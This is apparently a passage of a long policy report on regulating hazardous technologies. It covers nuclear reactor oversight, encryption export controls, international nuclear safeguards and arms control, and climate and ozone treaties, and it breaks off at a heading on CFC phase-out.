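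Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated what Germany lost by closing reactors after Fukushima. They used hourly data to predict what each power plant would have produced without the closures, and found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the nuclear output. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the closures caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they estimated the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it still from deaths. If the 2019 estimate is right, the closures would have to prevent the equivalent of an accident killing 11,000 people every ten years to save as many lives as were lost to the added pollution.

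German politicians, rather than a safety regulator, decided on those closures, so the study shows the harm from losing a working reactor, whatever the reason. A 2017 study by Edson Severnini bears more directly on regulation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC inspected plants more intensively, and in 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two large nuclear plants. Coal plants replaced the lost power. In the areas where pollution rose most, average birth weight fell by about 134 grams.

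The case for self-regulation is strongest here. Operators would have had no reason to adopt expensive rules that added little safety, and cheaper reactors could have replaced more coal. But another serious accident could have turned the public against nuclear power and reversed the shift away from coal. Requiring the regulator to count the harm from delay would address over-caution while keeping independent inspection.

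The United States has moved in that direction. A 2024 law directed the NRC to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went much further. It gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether to approve a new reactor, and directed it to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. When a lapse in federal funding later halted the NRC's normal operations, it continued work under the order, according to a notice posted above the summary of Wellock and Boyle's history.

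The NRC still licenses commercial reactors, but it is less independent of the White House. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. Another executive order lets the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, authorise some test reactors itself. This partly restores the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974, in which one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The new deadlines could cut needless delay or push reviewers to approve designs they do not yet understand, and it will take years of operation to find out which.

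### Encryption and the limits of control

State oversight can also fail when a state tries to control something it cannot contain. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, partly because it could hide messages from intelligence agencies. Exporters needed a licence, and officials readily approved only software with weak keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 Damien Doligez, a student in France, found a key in about eight days by trying values on roughly 120 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as long.

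US export controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for three years before prosecutors dropped the case. Officials did not stop the export of printed books, so supporters published the program's code on paper and volunteers abroad scanned it back into computers. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

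The controls weakened the encryption that ordinary people used, because large companies obeyed them. This may have helped intelligence agencies for a time. But criminals and foreign spies, the people officials worried about most, could easily find stronger encryption. The weak methods also outlasted the controls. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to use them.

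Firms and academic cryptographers did better than the government at making communications secure because they tested each other's methods in public and discarded the ones that failed. Their work fits the Cato Institute's preference for self-regulation driven by market forces over self-regulation that firms adopt to satisfy the government. But they wanted encryption to spread. If the software had been dangerous enough to justify secrecy, a voluntary agreement would have failed as well, because neither a company nor a state can recall copies. Officials have a better chance of controlling physical goods, such as enriched uranium or advanced computer chips.

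### Repairing a regulator

Whether these failures justify abolishing a regulator depends on what would happen without it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima was probably weakly captured. It did far too little, but without it TEPCO would have had no more reason to prepare for a tsunami.

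Having separate agencies promote and regulate a technology removes one motive for leniency. Japan did this in 2012, when it replaced its nuclear safety regulator with a new one outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But a regulator responsible only for safety gets no credit for the useful projects it approves, so separation can encourage over-caution. Congress can offset this by requiring the regulator to weigh the harm from delay, as the 2024 law does.

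Expertise is harder to provide. In the 1950s, congressional staff advised against splitting the AEC, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. An agency with too few experts has to trust the firm's experts, as the FAA did with MCAS. Higher pay can help, and so can a waiting period before officials join the firms they regulated, although a long one may put off good applicants.

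Publishing the evidence and reasons for a decision makes it harder for officials to ignore their advisers. After the dispute over the reactor near Detroit, Congress required the AEC to publish its outside experts' reports and hold a public hearing on every application. Few of the customers in Stigler's theory would read such documents, but journalists and campaign groups can read them on the customers' behalf. When the failed cooling tests became public, the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the AEC's response, and the AEC agreed to hold hearings.

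Courts can force an agency to follow the law. In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC's new chairman decided not to appeal, and told companies to stop expecting the agency to defend the industry's interests. Judges are less useful on technical questions, where they usually defer to the agency's experts. For example, the Supreme Court upheld the permit for the Detroit reactor in 1961, and the reactor's fuel melted five years later.

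Hearings and lawsuits also take time. The hearings on emergency cooling took up 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They led to what Walker calls small but important revisions.

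## How far did states bring nuclear technology under international control?

A national regulator can close a reactor at home but has no power over what other countries do with their uranium. Governments began trying to control that danger together in 1946, and their first plan went much further than anything they later carried out.

### A world owner for uranium

In early 1946 the American government asked five consultants how the world could use atomic energy without an arms race. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three company executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that inspections would not be enough. Power and bomb programmes both need uranium mines and refineries, so an inspector who finds a mine learns little about what its owner intends.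 But if only an international body may mine uranium, any national mine is a violation, whatever its purpose.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the refineries and the plants that made bomb material, and do its own weapons research. States could still operate power plants under licence, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Experts then believed this was technically possible, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that it is not. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would be far ahead of the others.

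President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch first revised it to return mining and refining to private companies and to demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and end with the United States handing over its bombs.

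Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan would have required it to give up both before the United States decided whether to proceed. The Soviet counter-proposal would have required the United States to give up its advantage first. It would have banned atomic weapons and destroyed existing ones within three months, but left each country to punish its own violators.

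In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The other two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained, which amounted to a veto. Baruch and the Soviet delegates had argued at length over the Security Council veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe agree with critics at the time that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without the Council's approval, and a vote for anything short of war would not have stopped the violator.

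Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed Soviet laboratories as targets for American bombers, so no level of openness suited both sides. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written less about the Soviet side, so their account of American motives is better supported than their account of Soviet ones.

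### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would help countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and check that they did not misuse it. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, finds that Eisenhower meant this "Atoms for Peace" proposal to limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear technology respectable, draw attention away from its military uses and shape the post-war order.

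States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. At first it generally inspected only the reactors and materials that governments had agreed to place under its supervision, so a country could accept inspectors at one reactor and run another without them. The agency did not own the world's mines or bomb plants, as the Authority proposed in 1946 would have. Röhrlich concludes that the system was built from the instruments states were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones.

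The IAEA also had to promote nuclear power while checking for its misuse, much as the American Atomic Energy Commission had to promote and regulate the same industry. The conflict is milder for the IAEA because it does not license plants, and national regulators remain responsible for their safety. But Atoms for Peace spread reactors and training to countries that had neither, which made inspections more necessary.

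### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, divides states by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five had: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but may not help others to get them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

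The superpowers had rejected each other's plans in 1946, but they had good reason to want this treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that agreement became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. By then, neither expected to win a nuclear war, and both stood to lose if more countries got the bomb. The treaty also required much less of them than the Baruch Plan would have, since they kept their arsenals and their mines.

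Members enforce the bargain unequally. Inspectors can check whether Sweden has diverted plutonium, but the treaty sets no deadline or numerical target for checking whether the United States has disarmed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the slow pace of disarmament among the concerns of states without nuclear weapons. Even so, only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

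### How inspectors account for bomb material

Safeguards under the treaty work in five steps:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it.
2. Plant operators record how much material arrives, how much leaves and how much remains, and the state sends these accounts to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas. An intact seal saves them from measuring the contents again, and a broken one tells them that somebody may have opened the container.
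4. Inspectors visit the plant to count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples for analysis.
5. If the state cannot explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's director general reports it to a board of 35 member states, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the council can order sanctions that bind every country.

For each plant and each accounting period, the IAEA calculates the "material unaccounted for":

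*M* = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

If all the measurements were perfect and nobody had diverted any material, *M* would be zero. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount someone would need for a first bomb. At an ordinary power station, the material comes in large fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, so they can easily notice a missing one.

A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel is much harder to check, because the plutonium flows through it in solution. Suppose such a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 percent, or 80 kilograms, which is enough for ten bombs. If inspectors accept a false alarm in one out of every twenty years when nothing is missing, about 260 kilograms would have to go missing for them to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss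 from the yearly balance. Inspectors therefore calculate the balance more often at such plants, and rely heavily on cameras and on instruments inside the process.

*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* names three conditions for a workable agreement: inspectors can detect a significant violation, they detect it in time, and somebody responds. Accounting can help with the first two, but only for material that inspectors know about.

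### What the inspectors did not see in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and checked the material Iraq had declared there, but they did not visit other buildings at the centre where Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere in the country. They found several secret attempts to enrich uranium. One used large electromagnets, a method that American engineers had used during the Second World War and then dropped as inefficient. Few foreign officials were looking for it as a result. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away.

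The IAEA already had a legal right to request special inspections of undeclared sites, but it had never used that right to look for a hidden programme, and it lacked information about where to look. Its members had designed the system to catch states that diverted nuclear material from their declared stocks, but Iraq had mostly built a separate, undeclared programme.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gives inspectors more information and access. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on producing nuclear fuel and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium, which can remain even after a government repaints a room. Analysts can tell from a particle how enriched the uranium is.

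About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can refuse it. Even where it is in force, inspectors need to know where to take swabs. An Iranian exile group publicly identified a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium there the following year. Without such tips, or intelligence from other governments, they would have to search a country the size of Iran more or less at random.

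### Suppliers and deserters

Governments can also stop a weapons programme from getting the equipment it needs. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting the next year to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. These meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group added equipment with both civil and nuclear uses to its lists. It also made full IAEA inspection a condition of most major sales to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states.

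The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not a treaty, and the group cannot punish a member. The guidelines resemble an industry code, except that each member state enforces them through its own export licences and criminal courts. Like industry codes, they do not bind outsiders, and members can agree to exceptions. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and had parts made in Malaysia, which did not belong to the group. In 2008 the members exempted India from the inspection condition at the urging of the United States, although India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

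North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and in 1992 told inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to see two waste sites that could have resolved the discrepancy, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States kept it in the treaty and froze its plutonium production, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

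Inspectors had detected the problem more than a decade before North Korea's first nuclear test, so the failure was in how states responded. The NPT lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 and again in 2003, but the council did not impose broad sanctions until after the test. China, which can veto any resolution, did not want its neighbour to collapse.

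Inspections also depend on the continued consent of states that stay in the treaty. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

### Did the treaty slow the spread?

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. In 2026, nine countries have them: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The gap between nine and 25 probably exaggerates what governments achieved, because Kennedy was describing a possibility while seeking support for a ban on nuclear tests, but few people in 1963 expected the number to be so small sixty years later.

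Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) credits the treaty with making the world safer. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only one member has left and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This record is impressive but partly a matter of definition, because a member can prepare to build a bomb and then leave, as North Korea did.

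Three of the four states that never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have nuclear weapons, compared with one of the roughly 190 others, leaving aside the five that the treaty allows to have them. This gap probably exaggerates the treaty's effect. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of a bomb, while many members had never wanted one and may have joined without changing their plans.

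In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the effect of states' existing willingness to bind themselves. They estimated this willingness from states' records on other treaties and adjusted for it when they compared members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu suggest that inspections give states better information about each other and make cheating less attractive, and that a government that breaks a treaty may face opposition at home.

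CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* questions whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect at all. It cites Fuhrmann and Lupu's own summary of 13 earlier studies, whose results differed. One difficulty is that a state's record on trade or human rights treaties may be a poor guide to how much it wants a bomb. Another is that so few states have ever pursued one that a different judgement about two or three of them could change the result.

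Other pressures coincided with the treaty. In the mid-1970s South Korea had a secret weapons programme and depended on American troops for its defence. The United States threatened to reconsider its protection, and South Korea gave up the programme and ratified the NPT. The threat probably mattered more than signing the treaty. But the treaty gave the United States a rule to cite and gave South Korea some assurance that its neighbours faced the same rule. It also allowed inspectors to check that South Korea kept its word. The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though nobody can say how many countries it held back.

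International safeguards are inexpensive. The IAEA's regular budget for them is roughly €150 million a year, less than the cost of a single modern fighter aircraft with its support. States without the bomb also kept access to nuclear power, which critics of the Baruch Plan had feared an international owner might restrict.

### The states' own arms race

The IAEA has never been responsible for inspecting the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. It can inspect only the civilian plants they volunteer. A separate treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. The governments that posed the largest nuclear danger therefore had no regulator above them.

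After the Baruch Plan failed, the global nuclear stockpile grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. It peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. The superpowers were in the same position as the two careless firms in the earlier example, but no regulator had the power to penalize them.

Several accidents and false alarms came close to disaster:

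- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding.
- In November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack, because data from a training exercise had entered the live system.
- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.

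As with reactor meltdowns, the absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if the risk had been 1 percent each year from the first Soviet test in 1949 to the Soviet Union's end in 1991, the world would have had about a 66 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war.

The superpowers eventually limited their weapons by treaty, and they inspected each other to catch cheating early. These treaties, along with unilateral cuts and the end of the Cold War, helped reduce the world total to roughly 12,000 warheads. But every agreement in the table has now ended.

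| Agreement | What it limited | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Expired in 1977 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads on each side, under agreed counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | Expired in February 2026 |

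New START had stopped working properly before it expired. Inspections ended during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the treaty's limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

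Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports the American argument that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, and that New START had left out Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia replied that any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France. Six months after New START expired, the two governments still had no dialogue on the subject, according to a source in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

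China has little reason to accept a limit yet. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each. Fox News gives about 4,000 each, probably because it leaves out retired warheads awaiting dismantling. China would take years to reach a common ceiling set at New START's level, while a ceiling at China's present level would force the United States and Russia to scrap most of their warheads.

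On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same declaration in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping prepare the way for the treaties of 1987 and 1991. In 1985, however, American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting in Geneva to discuss specific missiles.

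## Why was the response to climate change slower than the response to ozone loss?

Like the nuclear powers, governments that damage the atmosphere have no regulator above them. Yet they have largely stopped damaging the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limited the chemicals that destroy the layer, and countries have since phased out about 99 percent of them. A scientific assessment for the United Nations in 2022 expected the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. Greenhouse gas emissions, by contrast, grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which adds up to an increase of about half.

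### Ten countries and one atmosphere

Suppose ten countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 2 to every country, including the one that makes it. A country that acts alone pays 10 and gets back 2, so it loses 8. If all ten act, each pays 10 and gets back 20, so it gains 10. But however many others act, a country is 8 better off if it doesn't. If nine countries act and the tenth does not, the tenth gains 18 while the others gain 8 each.

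The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that a treaty without penalties can still keep a few members. Suppose that each of ten countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 10, that each cut benefits every country by 2, and that treaty members do whatever is best for them as a group. With six members, each cut is worth 12 to the group, so all six cut and each gains 2. If one left, the remaining five would only break even by cutting, so assume they would stop. The country that left would then lose its gain of 2, which gives it a reason to stay. A seventh country has no such reason to join, because it gains 12 as an outsider and would gain only 4 as a member. The treaty therefore stays at six members, and the world gains 60 instead of the 100 it would gain if all ten countries cut.

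Barrett also found that such treaties tend to achieve least when there is most to gain. If each cut were worth 5 to every country instead of 2, full cooperation would be worth 400, but by the same reasoning only three countries would sign, and the world would gain 120.

Trade penalties can change the result. A country is better off joining the treaty if it would lose more than 8 by staying out. Because the members impose the penalty, its size depends on how many there are. Suppose each member's trade restrictions make an outsider lose 2. An outsider loses 4 and stays out if there are two members, but loses 10 and is better off joining if there are five. Each new member then increases the penalty on the remaining outsiders. Such a treaty needs enough members at the start to make joining worthwhile for others. Its members also have to be willing to lose some trade themselves, or outsiders will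 not believe the threat.

### What else slowed governments down

Power stations, steelworks and buildings last for decades, and closing them early wastes much of what their owners paid. In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that the world's existing energy equipment would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its normal life, more than the world could emit and still have a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. A government that waits ten years to act has ten more years' worth of new equipment to replace.

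The harm from climate change arrives late, and people usually give less weight to a distant loss than to an immediate one. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, $1,000 billion of damage fifty years from now counts as about $141 billion today. At 1 percent, it counts as about $608 billion. Economists disagree about the right rate, but a minister facing an election in three years has reason to use a high one. Much of the damage will also fall on poor countries, whose citizens have no vote in the countries that emitted most of the greenhouse gas.

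Some companies that knew about the danger encouraged the public to doubt it. In 2023, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked every global warming projection they could find that ExxonMobil's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 (*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*). They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers. The scientists had modelled 12 of them, mostly with academic co-authors, and had taken the rest from other researchers.

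Supran and colleagues compared the projections with later temperatures and found that 10 of the 16 matched the observed rate of warming, within the margin of error. Of the other six, four predicted too little warming and two too much. When the researchers allowed for errors in the forecasts of greenhouse gases, 12 of the 16 matched. Depending on the method of counting, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C.

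The researchers also gave each projection a "skill score". A score of 100 percent means perfect agreement with the observations, and a score below zero means a forecast of no warming would have done better. The company's own models averaged 72 percent. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

In public, the company's leaders described the science as much weaker. Borenstein and Bussewitz (2023), in *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*, report that chief executive Lee Raymond dismissed projections in 1999 as resting on "completely unproven climate models". His successor called the models "not competent" in 2013.

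ExxonMobil replied that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that critics had recast honest internal debates as a disinformation campaign. It also pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed publications. This is a better answer to the charge that the company hid its research than to the charge that its executives contradicted that research. If company scientists knew about as much as everyone else in the field, their chief executive had little basis for calling the models unproven.

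ExxonMobil also cited a case it won in New York in 2019, in which the judge praised its staff's careful work. But the state had accused the company of misleading investors about its finances, and the judge wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", according to Michigan Public's *Exxon climate predictions were accurate decades ago. Still it sowed doubt* (2023).

The three researchers who wrote the study are not neutral. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work, according to the University of Miami's record of the paper by Supran and colleagues, and two of the three had advised plaintiffs in lawsuits against oil companies. These ties matter more for their account of the company's motives than for the projections, which anyone can compare with the temperature record.

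Nobody can say how many years doubt about climate change delayed the response. Governments had their own climate scientists, so ExxonMobil did not keep the facts from them. It probably did more to weaken public demand for action, because people who doubt the danger are harder to organise into the kind of campaign that Maxwell and colleagues modelled.

### Voluntary promises and carbon prices

Voluntary climate programmes have much the same record as Responsible Care. From the 1990s the US Energy Department let firms report their own emission cuts to a public registry. In a 2011 study of electric utilities, Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon found that participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose. Utilities that did not take part cut their emissions over the same period. Participants could report cuts despite rising emissions because the registry let them report only on selected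 projects.

Firms can also buy carbon credits, each of which is supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide that somebody else avoided emitting or removed from the air. It is hard to estimate what would have happened without the money. If a developer would have built a wind farm anyway, the credits it sells represent no reduction. In 2024 Benedict Probst and colleagues reviewed studies of 2,346 credit projects and estimated that less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions. Sellers earn more by exaggerating reductions and buyers get cheaper credits, so neither has much reason to object. A United Nations scheme had issued many of the credits in the sample, so public approval did not solve the problem.

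Banks made a more ambitious promise in April 2021, when they founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Its members, which grew to more than 140 banks, pledged to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. But using European loan records, Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found in 2024 that banks with net-zero commitments had not reduced lending to the sectors they had targeted. These banks' borrowers were also no more likely to cut emissions.

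The largest American banks left the alliance between December 2024 and January 2025, as Republican politicians accused it of breaking antitrust law and a new president hostile to climate policy prepared to take office. Large British and Swiss banks left that summer. In October 2025 the remaining members voted to end the alliance as a membership body and keep only its guidance. The alliance could not stop banks from leaving when membership became politically inconvenient, because there was no penalty for leaving.

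Governments have instead put a price on emissions, either by taxing them or by issuing a limited number of permits that firms can trade. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 such schemes. Each study estimated what emissions would have been without the price, usually by comparing firms or regions that faced it with others that did not.

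| Schemes | Average cut in emissions | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All schemes | 10.4 percent | 8.9 to 11.9 |
| All schemes, corrected for publication bias | 6.8 percent | 5.6 to 8.1 |
| Chinese regional pilots | 13.1 percent | 11.1 to 15.2 |
| European Union permit market | 7.3 percent | 4.0 to 10.5 |
| British Columbia carbon tax | 5.4 percent | 1.2 to 9.6 |

Publication bias arises because researchers and journals prefer striking results. To correct for it, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues kept only the estimates with enough statistical power to detect an effect reliably, about 30 percent of the total. They also judged 46 percent of the studies to have a medium or high risk of bias for other reasons, such as a badly chosen comparison group, but removing those studies hardly changed the average.

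An earlier review by Jessica Green estimated that carbon pricing cut emissions by only 0 to 2 percent, but that was a yearly rate, while the new review measured the total difference after a carbon price was introduced. A scheme that cut emissions by 1 percent a year would have cut them by 6.8 percent after seven years, so the two reviews may disagree less than they seem to.

Carbon prices therefore work, although most have been too low or too narrow to do much on their own. The European market covers about 38 percent of the region's emissions, so if the 7.3 percent cut applies only to those, it is less than 3 percent of the total. A higher price should achieve more, but in the review, prices could not explain the differences between schemes. The Chinese pilots achieved a large cut with average prices of $3 to $8 a tonne. Perhaps Chinese officials also pressed firms in other ways, and the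 studies attributed some of the resulting cut to the price.

Governments also abandon climate measures, as Australia did when it repealed its carbon tax after two years. But the repeal required an act of parliament, while an American bank could leave an alliance just by announcing it.

### Kyoto and Paris

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to cut their emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that July against joining any climate treaty without targets for developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. In 2011, Canada was far from meeting its target and announced that it would leave.

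Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent. But countries negotiated their own targets for that period and could refuse to accept one, so the penalty had little force. The countries that stayed in met their targets as a group. Russia and several of its neighbours had met theirs before anyone signed, because their industries had collapsed with the Soviet Union.

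Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, partly because each sets its own target. Members must submit a target and report on progress, but they have no legal duty to meet the target, so the agreement resembles a voluntary programme for governments. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its latest comparison of countries' promises with what the agreement's goals require. Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, almost the same as the year before. UNEP concluded that warming will now pass 1.5°C, the lower of the agreement's two limits, by more than a tenth of a degree. On the lowest path it still considers available, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100.

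| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from 2025 levels needed for the lowest path | 18 percent | 45 percent |
| Cut if countries fully keep their pledges | 5 to 8 percent | 11 to 15 percent |

Under current policies, warming would reach 2.8°C by 2100, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). It would reach 2.6°C if countries kept their pledges and continued making similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also met their longer-term net-zero targets. A year earlier, the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges. In Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, a co-author of the new report said the outlook had worsened because the United States left the Paris Agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards.

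Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion, according to a UNEP summary reprinted in the blog Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Free riding explains only part of that contrast, since many of the 124 are poor countries whose people are getting electricity and cars for the first time. Still, growth in emissions has slowed to 0.8 percent a year since 2016, and countries have installed solar and wind power faster than even optimistic forecasters expected.

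### How governments phased out CFCs

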